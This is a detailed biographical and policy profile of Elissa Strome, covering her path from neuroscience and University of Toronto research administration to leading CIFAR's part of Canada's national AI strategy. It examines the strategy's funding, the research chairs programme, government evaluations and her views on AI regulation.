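# Elissa Strome: from research administration to leading Canada's Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR

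## Who is Elissa Strome, and what is the strategy she leads?

Elissa Strome trained as a neuroscientist and later became a manager of research programmes. Since 2 January 2018 she has been executive director of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a federal programme for AI research and talent, at the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity. She still held the post on 16 September 2026, according to Be Giant's interview of that date, *An AI expert on Canada’s tech independence*.

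Journalists sometimes shorten her title to executive director of CIFAR, which wrongly implies that she runs the organization. Hemmadi (2026) did so in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*, as did BetaKit's *Evolving Canada’s AI strategy with CIFAR’s Elissa Strome*, an introduction to a 2024 podcast interview. CIFAR's president and chief executive is Stephen Toope, who signed its *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026). BetaKit also called her the "mastermind" of the Strategy, which does not fit the dates. The federal government announced the Strategy in its March 2017 budget, and the money and main components were already in place when Bawagan (2017) reported her appointment for CIFAR on 27 November. Any influence she has had on the Strategy therefore began with how CIFAR carried out that first design.

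### CIFAR and its early AI programmes

CIFAR brings together researchers from different universities and countries to work on a shared problem, and pays for their collaboration. It is not part of government, but is funded partly by the governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec, and partly by foundations, individuals and companies. Much of the published writing about the Strategy comes from CIFAR, so its praise for the programme, including its rankings of its own researchers, is best read as a grant recipient's account of its own work.

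CIFAR started its first AI research programme in 1983, long before the Strategy, as BetaKit noted. Innovating Canada's *Canada's AI Vision*, a Q&A with Strome, traces today's systems to work that Geoffrey Hinton, Richard Sutton and other researchers in Canada began in the 1980s. In 2004 Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a CIFAR programme on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Few people in the field expected much of the approach then, but CIFAR funded it, and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun in New York joined. By 2017 neural networks were the main reason governments and companies cared about AI.

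The Government of Canada's web page about the programme, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, gives no reason for the government's decision to turn to CIFAR in 2017. The obvious explanation is that CIFAR had supported the successful line of research for more than a decade and knew the people whom the government wanted to keep in the country. It probably helped that CIFAR has no campus of its own, since the money had to go to three cities whose universities compete for the same professors.

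### The original design

The government put $125 million (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) into the first phase, which ran from 2017 to 2022. The purpose was narrow. The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) describes it as strengthening the country's talent base and its competitiveness in AI research. Bawagan listed four components:

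- support for three AI institutes: Amii (the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute) in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto;
- the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a new set of awards for researchers at those institutes;
- a programme on AI in society, to examine social, economic and philosophical questions;
- a national programme of research activities that would bring the institutes and other researchers together.

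The chairs are central to the strategy's design. A chair here is a five-year funding award to a professor at a Canadian university, not a separate job. The money helps the university and the institute pay for the professor and the laboratory, and it supports graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Every holder is affiliated with one of the three institutes but may work in a different city. Amii's list, for example, includes professors in Vancouver, Regina and Ottawa, so a programme built around three cities also reaches universities elsewhere.

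The strategy was a bet that students and companies would gather around Canada's best researchers if the country kept them. Its four components did not include getting businesses to use AI or buying computers. Strome still argues for the programme in terms of people. In May 2026, she said that they "represent the greatest value in any AI ecosystem" (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*).

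### Who pays and who decides

The federal government funds the strategy and decides how long the funding will last. CIFAR runs the chairs and the national research and training programmes, and coordinates the institutes' work. The institutes are separate organisations with their own leaders. They house the researchers, do much of the recruiting, and work with companies.

In May 2026, the government and CIFAR jointly announced $24 million in federal funding for 42 new or renewed chairs, held by professors at nine universities. About three-quarters of them had ties to Amii. Its chief executive, Cam Linke, had told Hemmadi the previous summer that researchers who work in two fields would drive much of AI's impact, and Amii had been looking for such people outside computer science. Amii's hiring priorities therefore shaped a national round of awards that CIFAR administered and the federal government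 paid for.

CIFAR now describes its role more modestly than it once did, mostly because of the Strategy's second phase. In 2017 Bawagan, writing for CIFAR, said it was "implementing" the $125 million Strategy in partnership with the institutes, and put CIFAR's name in front of the Strategy's. By 2026 Davidson, also writing for CIFAR, described the Strategy as a national initiative of the federal government in which CIFAR has "a key delivery partner role".

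### The second phase: commercialization, standards and computing

The government funded a second phase in its 2021 budget, and François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, launched it on 22 June 2022. *CIFAR announces plans for second phase of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Sandusky, 2022) gives the total as more than $443 million over ten years, with up to $208 million for CIFAR. The government's web page puts the total at $443.8 million and divides the spending into commercialization, standards, and talent and research, which includes computing. The amounts below are from that page, except the figure for the Global Innovation Clusters, which comes from a June 2022 government release (Government of Canada, 2022).

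| Recipient | Amount | Fiscal years | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | $208 million | 2021–22 to 2030–31 | Research chairs, academic training centres at the institutes, CIFAR's national programmes |
| Global Innovation Clusters (federally backed industry consortia) | $125 million | – | Helping smaller companies bring AI to market |
| Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute | $60 million, up to $20 million each | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Turning research into commercial applications |
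| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | $40 million | 2022–23 to 2026–27 | Computing capacity for AI researchers |
| Standards Council of Canada | $8.6 million | 2021–22 to 2025–26 | Developing AI standards and promoting their use |

These lines add up to $441.6 million, $2.2 million short of the official total. The difference probably comes from the chair funding. At the launch, BetaKit divided CIFAR's share into $160 million for academic talent and $48 million for its research and training programmes, but Hemmadi later reported that CIFAR administers $162.2 million for the chairs. Using Hemmadi's figure instead of the $160 million brings the sum to the official total.

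The share that passes through CIFAR, about 47 per cent, matters more for understanding Strome's job. In 2017 CIFAR could fairly claim to be carrying out the whole Strategy. Since 2021 "the Strategy" has been the name of a larger federal package, and CIFAR handles the research and talent side of it. Strome's title has stayed the same, but she is not responsible for some of what the Strategy now covers, such as the Clusters' record on commercialization.

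The government added $174 million in its 2024 Fall Economic Statement. The institutes received $24 million of this for commercialization, over three years starting in 2025–26. The government's page does not show who receives the other $150 million.

### AI for All

By 2024 people in Canadian AI were talking about a third phase. The heads of Mila and the Vector Institute speculated about it on stage at a Montreal conference, and Strome told BetaKit that she wanted continued "deep investments" in research and talent. "With a billion dollars you could do a lot," she said. In July 2025 CIFAR and the three institutes formally asked the government for another $186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036. They warned that Canada would soon have no way to recruit more AI researchers. The government did not immediately agree, Hemmadi reported, but announced that it would update the whole national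 strategy. By May 2026 CIFAR had committed the last of its money for chairs. Strome said existing awards were funded until at least March 2027, so a decision within the fiscal year would leave no gap.

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national strategy with a much wider scope, called AI for All rather than phase three. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) set targets of 250,000 new AI-related jobs within five years and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. The full text, the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), has six pillars: protecting the public, teaching people to use AI, spreading it through the economy, building Canadian-controlled infrastructure, helping Canadian AI companies grow, and forming alliances abroad. Research talent is one part of the infrastructure pillar. The large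 sums go to other areas, including $700 million to give smaller companies affordable computing, $500 million for regional programmes that help businesses adopt and commercialize AI, and a $500 million growth fund for AI companies. Since 2017, the emphasis has moved from producing research to using it.

CIFAR has one explicit assignment in the document. The government will increase the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs "from 130 to nearly 200 researchers", but it gives no dollar figure or date. The document is light on timelines and details, as *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) points out. The starting number is also out of date. Davidson had counted 143 chairs two weeks earlier, and University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* also used 143 as the baseline. On that count, the expansion would add fewer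 than 60 researchers rather than nearly 70.

The published strategy gives the institutes more tasks, which are to turn more of their research into companies, give industry technical help with using AI, and expand AI teaching for the public. It includes $130 million for their commercialization programmes, part of it for placing entrepreneurs in residence. It also includes $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body. CIFAR runs that institute's academic research programme, but the strategy does not mention the programme or specify whether any of the money is for it. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) puts the commitments to the three institutes and the safety institute at over $200 million. These two amounts total $180 million, and the strategy does not itemise the rest.

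The government's own texts leave unclear whether AI for All replaces the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, renews it, or runs beside it. AI for All never names the older Strategy in its fifty pages, and the Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* mentions neither the older Strategy nor CIFAR. The government's page about the older Strategy links to AI for All at the top, then lists it further down among "other" federal initiatives on AI, as if the two ran side by side. The same page still shows the older Strategy's second phase running to 2031.

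Others have drawn their own conclusions about whether the existing strategy is being renewed or replaced. CIFAR welcomed a "renewed" national strategy and said it had been a core partner since 2017, a reading that favours CIFAR because it has a programme to protect. Hemmadi treated the May 2026 awards as among the existing strategy's last, which implies that it is being replaced. In November 2026, when CIFAR named six more chairs, McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* presented the programme as part of AI for All and did not mention the older name in its summary.

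Most likely, AI for All is now the national strategy and has absorbed the chairs programme, while the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy continues as a set of funding commitments. CIFAR's commitment is the longest of those with published dates and lasts until March 2031. Three months after AI for All launched, Strome's title still included the older name.

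## How did a neuroscientist come to manage research programmes?

Strome came to artificial intelligence through administration. As a neuroscientist, she studied brain damage in rats, and her research had no connection with Hinton's artificial neural networks. Before CIFAR hired her, she spent about a decade at the University of Toronto, most recently running a consortium that gave small companies access to advanced computers.

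### Doctoral research on Parkinson's disease

For her 2006 doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, *The effects of electroconvulsive therapy in an animal model of Parkinson’s Disease*, Strome studied how a treatment for depression might also help people with Parkinson's disease. In Parkinson's, the brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical messenger, gradually die, and patients lose control of their movements. The treatment, electroconvulsive therapy, passes a current through the brain to set off a short seizure, and it seems to ease the movement symptoms of Parkinson's for several weeks. A provincial funder supported the project in 2004. Health Research BC's project summary, *The effects of electroconvulsive therapy in an animal model of Parkinson's disease*, gives the practical reason for the work: the existing drugs can have debilitating side effects and become less effective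 over time.

Strome used rats whose dopamine cells had been damaged with a toxin, 6-hydroxydopamine. Some received the shocks, and others had a sham treatment with anaesthetic and electrodes but no current. The treatment lasted ten days, according to *Noninvasive Neuromodulation in Parkinson's Disease*, a review of animal studies by Muksuris, Scarisbrick and colleagues (2023). The treated rats used their hind legs better when walking along a tapered beam, but their front legs did not improve. Their brains also showed more binding at the D1 and D3 dopamine receptors, but not at D2. Receptors are the sites on cells where dopamine attaches, and binding is a rough measure of how many are available.

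Strome concluded that the results supported further use and study of the therapy alongside other Parkinson's treatments. A rat study alone is weak support for using it on patients. Movement also improved in later rodent experiments, but doctors still rarely use the therapy for Parkinson's, according to Muksuris and colleagues.

After her doctorate, Strome did postdoctoral research at Lund University in Sweden. According to the OECD's biography of her, *Elissa Strome*, she decided after Lund to move into "research strategy, policy and leadership", but the biography gives no reason. She was working at the University of Toronto by 2008.

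### The university's research office

A university research office helps professors win grants and makes sure the university spends the money as the funder requires. The University of Toronto's office came under the vice-president for research. Its annual report, *Sustaining Research Excellence* (2010), puts research funding for the university and its partner hospitals at $917 million in 2009–10. One branch of the office handled grant applications and accounts, another dealt with companies and inventions, and a third oversaw research ethics and financial reporting.

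Strome joined in 2008, the year the office set up a small Strategic Initiatives team outside those branches. She became the team's director. CIFAR's announcement of her appointment (2017) lists that title without dates. By the end of 2010 the team had a director, a special projects officer and an administrative assistant. The annual report's account of the team does not name the director, so Strome may have been promoted later.

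The team studied the university's strengths in chosen fields, organized professors into research clusters and arranged partnerships with outside organizations. It also built catalogues and databases of the university's research so that the office could respond faster to funders' calls for proposals. In 2010 it took over the university's strategy for winning major prizes. The report lists Hinton's Herzberg medal, the highest honour of Canada's science and engineering research council, among that year's successes.

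By 2012, strategic initiatives had grown to include a five-year research plan for the whole university and research agreements with institutions in Brazil and Taiwan, according to the University of Toronto's *Beyond Sustained Success* (2013).

Much of this work was a response to a change in how governments funded research. In the mid-1990s, most of the university's research money came as fairly simple grants to individual professors. By 2010, the federal and Ontario governments favoured large collaborations between several universities, often with companies. These projects took more administration. The most complicated agreements were changed after an award about three times as often as grants from the federal research councils.

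Toronto had been slow to apply for the new programmes, and its share of federal research funding had slipped. It also lost professorships as a result, because the federal government allots Canada Research Chairs, which predate the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, according to each university's share of federal grants. Toronto's allocation fell to 238 chairs in 2011–12. The office set a target of 250 and had reached 248 by the 2013–14 allocation. Strome learned research administration in an office preoccupied with partnerships and with funding for professors, both of which were central to her later job.

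### How SOSCIP worked

SOSCIP closely fitted the new style of funding. IBM and seven Ontario universities, led by Toronto and Western University, launched it in April 2012. The University of Toronto's *Supercomputing network proves the idea can work. Next goal* (2014) lists $175 million from IBM, $20 million from the federal government and $15 million from Ontario. IT World Canada's *SOSCIP is making Ontario a hub for innovation* (2017) puts Ontario's initial contribution at $20 million, perhaps through confusion with the federal amount.

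IBM probably provided part of its share in kind. Jennifer MacLean, who succeeded Strome as executive director, said the company had donated software and at first employed all the postdoctoral researchers on the projects. Her University of Toronto interview, *'We want to stay at the forefront,' says new director*, also gives the clearest account of how a project came together.

Usually a small company had a problem that needed more computing power than it could afford, or a type of machine it could not rent commercially. SOSCIP found a professor who had the right knowledge and was willing to work to the company's timetable, and helped the two sides negotiate over intellectual property. A scientific committee checked that the research plan was sound and could be finished on time. The project then got access to one of the consortium's computers, with technical help from SOSCIP and IBM staff.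 Ontario Centres of Excellence, which channelled provincial money into such projects, provided further funding and a business development team.

Companies mostly came for the computers, but MacLean thought the researchers were at least as useful to them. A postdoctoral researcher who solved the original problem might also suggest several other ideas to the company. She recalled that in 2011 companies would say they did not need an "egghead", while some professors had no interest in working with industry. Both attitudes had softened by 2018, she said, partly because government funding now rewarded collaboration and because graduate students knew most of them would not find academic jobs.

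The computers suited different kinds of work. Toronto had an IBM Blue Gene/Q, then the fastest supercomputer in Canada, which was good for large simulations. Western had a cloud system for data analysis and another with chips that users could reconfigure for particular tasks. By early 2018 the consortium had six systems. The newest were IBM's Watson, an AI system, and a machine with graphics processors, which researchers use to train neural networks.

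One project brought together IBM, a company called Theralase and Vaughn Betz, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Toronto. They were building a simulator to show how light from a fibre-optic probe would travel through a patient's body. Doctors could eventually use it with drugs that destroy tumours when light activates them, while limiting damage to nearby tissue.

Some projects already used AI. Analytics 4 Life, a start-up, ran its models on IBM's cloud to look for a non-invasive way to diagnose heart problems. By 2017 its clinical trial had more than 1,200 participants. In FedDev Ontario's *Taking collaborative innovation to a higher level*, the company's founder, Sunny Gupta, said that SOSCIP had sped up its work. FedDev Ontario is the federal agency that paid for SOSCIP, so it had good reason to choose a flattering example.

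### Growth from 2012 to 2018

SOSCIP first focused on cities, health, energy, water and computing. Three years after the launch, FedDev Ontario provided another $20 million and IBM promised $65 million in computing infrastructure, software and expertise. The new money allowed the consortium to add mining, advanced manufacturing, digital media and cybersecurity, according to the University of Toronto's *$20M opens high performance computing consortium to new research areas*. Carleton, Ryerson, York and Wilfrid Laurier universities had joined in April 2014, bringing the total to 11 universities.

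By 2017 SOSCIP had 15 academic members. IT World Canada called them all universities, but MacLean said one was a college. The published project figures are harder to compare because some cover all projects since 2012 and others cover only those under way at the time.

| Date | Academic members | Projects under way | Totals since 2012 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | 7 | – | 34 projects, 25 companies | University of Toronto |
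| February 2014 | 7 | More than 40 | 30 companies | University of Toronto |
| Spring 2017 | 15 | More than 40 | – | FedDev Ontario |
| 2017 | 15 | – | 107 projects, 62 companies | IT World Canada |
| 2018 | 15 | 85 | – | University of Toronto |

SOSCIP had more than 40 projects under way in both early 2014 and spring 2017, so new projects seem mainly to have replaced finished ones. The total of 107 therefore does not mean that many ever ran at once. A year later the figure was 85. Either the number roughly doubled after Strome's last spring there, or the university and FedDev Ontario counted differently.

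The trainee figures have the same problem. Strome told IT World Canada that 454 students and postdoctoral researchers had worked on projects, while FedDev Ontario counted just over 150 at work at about the same time.

These figures show that universities and companies wanted to take part, but not how much they gained. In 2014 the University of Toronto reported that SOSCIP's officials considered it a "runaway success" and that it had created more than 280 related jobs. The officials were judging their own programme less than two years after it began, and the article does not explain how they counted the jobs. The later articles do not give totals for products that reached the market or the companies' earnings from them.

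In 2017 Strome wanted to bring more large companies into SOSCIP, whose only lead industrial partner was IBM. She told IT World Canada that the car, finance and drug industries could also use SOSCIP's model. She left before much could come of this. When an interviewer asked MacLean about the idea in 2018, MacLean talked about supporting research in financial technology, cars and mining. That plan was more modest, since SOSCIP could support such research without finding another partner of IBM's size.

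### Her part in SOSCIP, and the conflicting dates

The OECD's biography credits Strome with "establishing and leading" SOSCIP, as does a later biography on the Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence*. There is good evidence that she led it, at least in 2017, when IT World Canada and FedDev Ontario both quoted her as executive director.

Her part in establishing it is less clear. The university's 2014 article names two co-chairs of the board: Paul Young, Toronto's vice-president for research and innovation, and Dan Sinai, an associate vice-president at Western. It does not mention Strome, but it does not name an executive director or any other staff either, so the omission is weak evidence about what she did.

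The university's 2012 annual report offers some indirect support for the biographies. It describes SOSCIP in its section on strategic initiatives, and that team's job included arranging outside partnerships. Strome probably did some of the work to set up the consortium, even if more senior people at the universities, IBM and the two governments made the main decisions. It would be safer to say that she "helped to establish" it.

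The two biographies also give different years for the end of her leadership posts at the university, 2015 in the OECD's and 2017 in the Canadian government's. The evidence for 2017 is much stronger. Ontario publishes an annual list of public employees who earn $100,000 or more, and Sunshine List Stats' *Elissa Strome* reproduces her entries. They list her as director of strategic initiatives from 2014 to 2016 and executive director of SOSCIP in 2017, with the University of Toronto as her employer throughout. On 13 December 2017, less than three weeks before she started at CIFAR, a federal research council awarded her $7,842 for a SOSCIP networking forum. The entry in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* still lists her at the University of Toronto.

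She therefore probably became executive director in late 2016 or early 2017. She may already have been running SOSCIP in 2015 under a different title, but the OECD's date would still be wrong, because its biography includes leading SOSCIP among the work that ended in 2015.

If the salary list is right, she was executive director for only about a year. Most of SOSCIP's growth came earlier, while she was director of strategic initiatives, and the published record does not show how much of that growth was due to her.

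## What has she done at CIFAR since 2018?

Alan Bernstein, then CIFAR's president, announced Strome's appointment on 27 November 2017, and she started on 2 January 2018. As Bawagan reported it, he explained the choice in general terms, calling her skilled and experienced and saying her background made her "perfect for the job". He was more specific about CIFAR's goal, which was to attract, train and keep outstanding AI scientists. CIFAR's press release listed her work at SOSCIP and in the university's research office, so CIFAR apparently wanted someone who could run a programme across several universities, not another AI researcher.

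From February 2020 she was also CIFAR's interim vice-president of research, according to the OECD's biography, *Elissa Strome*. The job extended beyond AI, since CIFAR has research programmes on subjects as different as consciousness and fungal disease. She probably held it for about six months, until 17 August 2020. On that date Mark Daley, a computer scientist at Western University, began a three-year secondment as vice-president, according to Western News' *Mark Daley named CIFAR vice president research* (2020).

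### What she decides and what others decide

Strome works with the heads of the three institutes but does not direct them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department in charge of the Strategy, has separate funding agreements with CIFAR, the institutes and the other recipients, so the institutes' commercialization money does not pass through CIFAR. CIFAR's own money depends on ministers, so Strome could only wait for an answer on the future of the chairs. She told Hemmadi in May 2026 that "we would be in trouble" without nine months of public discussion about a new AI strategy.

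Besides funding the chairs, CIFAR holds an annual meeting of chairholders, runs a summer school on machine learning, and gives small "catalyst" grants to early-stage projects. Applicants for these grants must work with a chairholder and people at other institutions. The paperwork is light and approval is quick. One recipient gained four new collaborators, including researchers at McGill, Toronto and the California Institute of Technology, according to the Government of Canada's evaluation of the second phase.

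Strome sees this sort of connection as the main change since she arrived. In *To make a real impact, we need to become more international*, an interview for Germany's Helmholtz Association, a research organization, she recalled universities "largely working in silos" and said the three institutes now "collaborate seamlessly". That is too generous, since the government's evaluators found gaps in coordination among AI institutions and among federal programmes, and their interviewees described most coordination between the Strategy's programmes as informal. However, CIFAR has a mandate to coordinate only research and talent, and some of the organizations involved were confused about this.

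Representing the Strategy abroad has become a larger part of CIFAR's work than the government planned. CIFAR staff and others told the evaluators that international work was now essential but that the second phase had not fully funded it. CIFAR was covering some of the cost from its own budget. The evaluators recommended that ISED look into dedicated support for this work.

Strome has kept arguing for partnerships with other countries. She told the Helmholtz Association that Germany's large industrial base and Canada's basic AI research would complement each other. In September 2026 she told Be Giant that partnerships with Britain, France and South Korea were at an early stage or under discussion.

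### How a researcher gets a chair

The institutes first decide where they want to grow and put candidates forward. Davidson lists the Vector Institute's two new chairs of May 2026 as "nominations". CIFAR has peer review committees, and the Strategy has an International Scientific Advisory Committee, which probably assesses the candidates' research. The Strategy also has a National Program Committee. At least four of its members hold chairs themselves, according to CIFAR's list of chairholders, so some recipients of the funding also help to run the programme. The list includes the programme's goals but no selection rules. It is unclear how much say Strome has in individual awards, though most of the important choices seem to be made before a name reaches her.

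Recruitment at the University of Alberta shows how much an institute can decide. Amii put $30 million into a recruitment campaign there, first announced in 2023, and CIFAR supported it. Vernon (2026) reports in *U of A, Amii announce successful $30M recruitment campaign* that the campaign had brought in 25 researchers by May 2026. CIFAR named 22 new chairs across the country on the day the university declared the campaign complete, and 15 of them were at the University of Alberta.

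If the 42 professors in the May 2026 round share the $24 million equally, each will receive about $571,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. The earlier awards seem to have been larger. Mila (2021) reported that the Strategy had allocated $86.5 million for 109 chairs since 2017, an average of about $794,000. The two sums may not cover exactly the same costs, but a drop of more than a quarter, before inflation, suggests that CIFAR has been giving less to each chair.

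Chairholders particularly value flexibility in recruiting researchers and students, which 85 per cent named as a benefit of the programme in the government's survey. They can also change subject quickly, and some have used the money to move into AI safety.

Professors who hold chairs can also work for companies. CIFAR lists Roger Grosse as affiliated with Anthropic and Colin Raffel with Hugging Face, both American AI companies. When CIFAR renewed Jeff Clune's chair in May 2026, he had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to build self-improving AI. Hemmadi reported that investors had valued it at US$4 billion. Public money thus supports some researchers who also have well-funded employers or companies. The argument for this is that they keep teaching in Canada and their students gain industry contacts.

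### From the first cohort to 143 chairs

CIFAR presented its first chairs at the Strategy's annual meeting in December 2018, eleven months after Strome started. The trade publication *Research Money* reported this on 5 December, according to *Mentions*, its index of articles about her. In January 2021, 29 new appointments brought the total to 109.

When Mila announced that round, it claimed that the Strategy had "attracted more than 100 of the world's top AI researchers to Canada". But CIFAR (2021) counted only 57 researchers who had taken their first faculty job in Canada as chairs. The others, nearly half, presumably had Canadian posts already and so were not attracted to Canada by the Strategy, though keeping them was also one of the programme's goals.

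The number of chairs has grown more slowly since then, and the published counts differ slightly. In *Looking ahead*, a March 2025 interview on CIFAR's website, Strome said there were over 130 chairs (Brooks, 2025). CIFAR's impact report for 2024–25 gives 126 "active" ones. Strome may have been counting people whose terms had ended or not yet begun.

| Date | Chairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 109 | Mila |
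| 2021–22 | 113 | Government of Canada |
| 2022–23 | 121 | Government of Canada |
| 2023–24 | 129 | Government of Canada |
| 2024–25 | 126 | CIFAR |
| May 2026 | 143 | Davidson |

In October 2025, *Advancing AI research in Canada* (Brooks, 2025) reported a round in which CIFAR appointed two new chairs and renewed ten. The May 2026 round was more balanced, with 22 new chairs and 20 renewals, but Mila received no new chairs.

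"We have reached our absolute critical mass," Strome told Hemmadi that month. It was an odd thing to say while CIFAR was asking the government for money to expand the programme. She may have meant that the network was now large enough to attract people by itself. She said some leading researchers chose Canada for its quality of life and the chance to join such a network, even though Silicon Valley companies offered a lot of money.

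CIFAR named six more chairs in autumn 2026, probably by mid-October. McGill University reported this on 20 November, but HEC Montréal's *Une chaire en IA Canada-CIFAR attribuée à Eva Portelance* (2026), dated 16 October, already mentions six new chairs. At least three of the six are in Montreal, where Mila is based. Portelance is an assistant professor at HEC Montréal, a business school. David Meger and AJung Moon are at McGill. Meger works on robots for forests, oceans and other unpredictable places, and Moon develops ways to test the safety of robots before anyone uses them.

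CIFAR had committed all its existing chair money by May, so the new awards probably draw on the expansion promised in AI for All or on money that departing chairholders left unspent.

### The results she cites

In the March 2025 interview, Strome said Canada's "cohort of AI talent" had grown by an average of 38 per cent a year since 2018, faster than in the United States, Britain, Germany, France or Italy. She credited the Strategy's efforts to train, attract and keep people. She did not define the cohort or name a source for the figure. Steady growth at that rate would have made the cohort about seven times larger by 2024.

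The number most likely covers everyone with AI skills or an AI job. It cannot refer to the chairs, which increased by about 7 per cent a year between 2021–22 and 2023–24. Strome pointed out in the same interview that demand for AI skills was rising worldwide, so the Strategy deserves only part of the credit.

She also said Canada had the world's third-largest pool of AI researchers in the top 0.5 per cent by citations. This is hard to reconcile with the government's evaluation, which uses rankings by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. Canada ranked second for elite researchers in 2019, with 10 per cent of the world's top 0.5 per cent, but sixth in 2022, with 3 per cent. Canada gained AI researchers over those years, but more slowly than other countries. The two rankings may measure different things, but without a source for hers, the evaluation's figures are more reliable.

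Some of her other claims have more support. The evaluation confirms that Canada was second in the world for AI papers per person in 2024. She ranked the country fifth for AI start-ups, and CIFAR's impact report, based on Stanford University's AI Index, gives the same rank for new high-potential start-ups, of which it counts 481. In May 2026 she called the chairs "the third most impactful research group globally", but neither she nor CIFAR explained who had ranked the groups, or how.

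### What the government's evaluators found

ISED has evaluated the programme twice. In the first evaluation, which covered April 2016 to March 2021, ISED concluded that the chairs programme had attracted and kept researchers, who in turn attracted students. It also credited CIFAR with improving coordination among the institutes. But it found problems with the self-reported publication data from CIFAR's researchers, including suspiciously high values and joint papers counted more than once, and recommended quality checks. CIFAR's publication totals from those years should therefore be read with some caution.

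The second evaluation found that CIFAR had 129 chairs in 2023–24, close to its target of 135 by March 2026. Chairholders had supervised 310 graduates that year, almost twice the target. In the survey, 61 per cent of chairs said they had considered a research job abroad, and 42 per cent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR's money. Nineteen per cent said their work had led to new companies, 18 in all.

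These answers come from 72 of the 120 chairs surveyed, all of whom had an interest in the funding continuing. The interviews had a similar weakness, because all 38 interviewees were ISED managers, executives or board members of funded organizations, chairholders or members of the Strategy's committees. The evaluation does not compare chairholders with similar researchers who had no chair. It is good evidence that CIFAR carried out the programme and that the recipients valued it, but poor evidence of how many of them would otherwise have left Canada.

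### Did the second phase deliver?

In September 2024 Strome told BetaKit that CIFAR had "delivered on our objectives" for phase two. But BetaKit wrote that Canada was "once again behind on regulation, commercialization, and capitalization". Start-ups at the Montreal conference where she gave the interview had complained about commercialization, investment and government purchasing. BetaKit also compared the government's $2.4 billion commitment to AI with the US$104 billion that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet had spent on capital investment in the first half of 2024, most of it on AI infrastructure.

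The disagreement is partly about whose objectives count. BetaKit accepted that much of what it criticized was far outside CIFAR's remit, and CIFAR's own numbers were close to or above target. The government's evaluators agreed with BetaKit on the wider problem. They reported that only 4.7 per cent of Canadian firms had adopted AI as of 2024, which put Canada 28th among OECD countries. They blamed slow adoption and commercialization for Canada's fall in international AI rankings. More than half of the companies surveyed in the Global Innovation Clusters' projects named access to venture capital as a barrier.

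The fall in Canada's share of elite researchers is more awkward for Strome, because CIFAR created the chairs to keep such people in the country. The 2022 ranking came early in the second phase, and the decline might have been worse without the programme. Still, "delivered on our objectives" is a fair description of CIFAR's workload but not of Canada's standing, because CIFAR could meet a target for the number of chairs even as Canada's share of elite researchers fell.

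Strome has since said much the same about capital as BetaKit. She told Be Giant in September 2026 that Canada had to "do a better job" of giving start-ups the resources, expertise and money to grow at home.

### Advisory posts and awards

Strome's outside posts mostly concern AI policy and health. Her biographies rarely give dates for them, so some may have ended:

- **Federal AI Advisory Council.** The government set it up in May 2019. Research Money's index includes its article on the launch, so she may have been a founding member. She has also co-chaired its working group on public awareness, according to an undated biography from the Toronto innovation centre MaRS, *Elissa Strome*.
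- **Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group.** This federal group appears in Fulbright Canada's *Dr. Elissa Strome*. She also sits on the board of Fulbright Canada, which runs academic exchanges with the United States.
- **OECD expert groups.** She belongs to its network of AI experts and its group on AI in health. The OECD lists her as a government representative, although CIFAR is a charity.
- **Health Canada.** She is on its expert advisory committee for AI in health.
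- **Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence.** The Government of Canada's biography of her as a member dates from 2023 or later. It also lists a seat on the advisory board of York University's Centre for AI & Society.

The federal council may now have less influence than before. On 2 October 2026, Carney named a separate 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence to advise him and the government (Hemmadi, 2026, *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*). ISED describes the new council as complementing the existing bodies. Its members include Bengio and Sanja Fidler, who both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so researchers from Strome's programme can advise the prime minister directly.

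She received the Womxn in Data Science Lifetime Achievement Award in 2022 and a special jury recognition at the Women in AI Awards North America in 2023, both for her support for women and gender-diverse people in science and technology. In its first evaluation, ISED had told CIFAR to open more opportunities to under-represented groups and to collect better data about them. In 2023–24, 61 per cent of chairs identified with at least one of these groups, which are not limited to women. The second evaluation has no figures for the two previous years, so it is impossible to tell whether the share had risen.

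## What has she said and done about AI safety and regulation?

Strome set out her views on regulation in most detail on 5 February 2024, when she testified by video to the House of Commons industry committee. The committee was studying the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the government had introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, alongside a new privacy law. AIDA would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems and left much of the detail to later regulations. By then, the industry minister had proposed amendments that listed the high-impact categories and extended the bill to general-purpose systems, such as large language models. A commissioner who answered to the minister would have overseen the law.

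### Speed, flexibility and investment

Strome gave the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology three priorities, according to the official transcript, *Evidence, Number 108* (2024). The first was speed. She said that Canada had built up its AI talent but that its regulation and infrastructure had not kept up. She argued that regulation "will not hinder innovation but will enhance it", because it would give companies stability and help Canadian products compete and work with other countries' systems.

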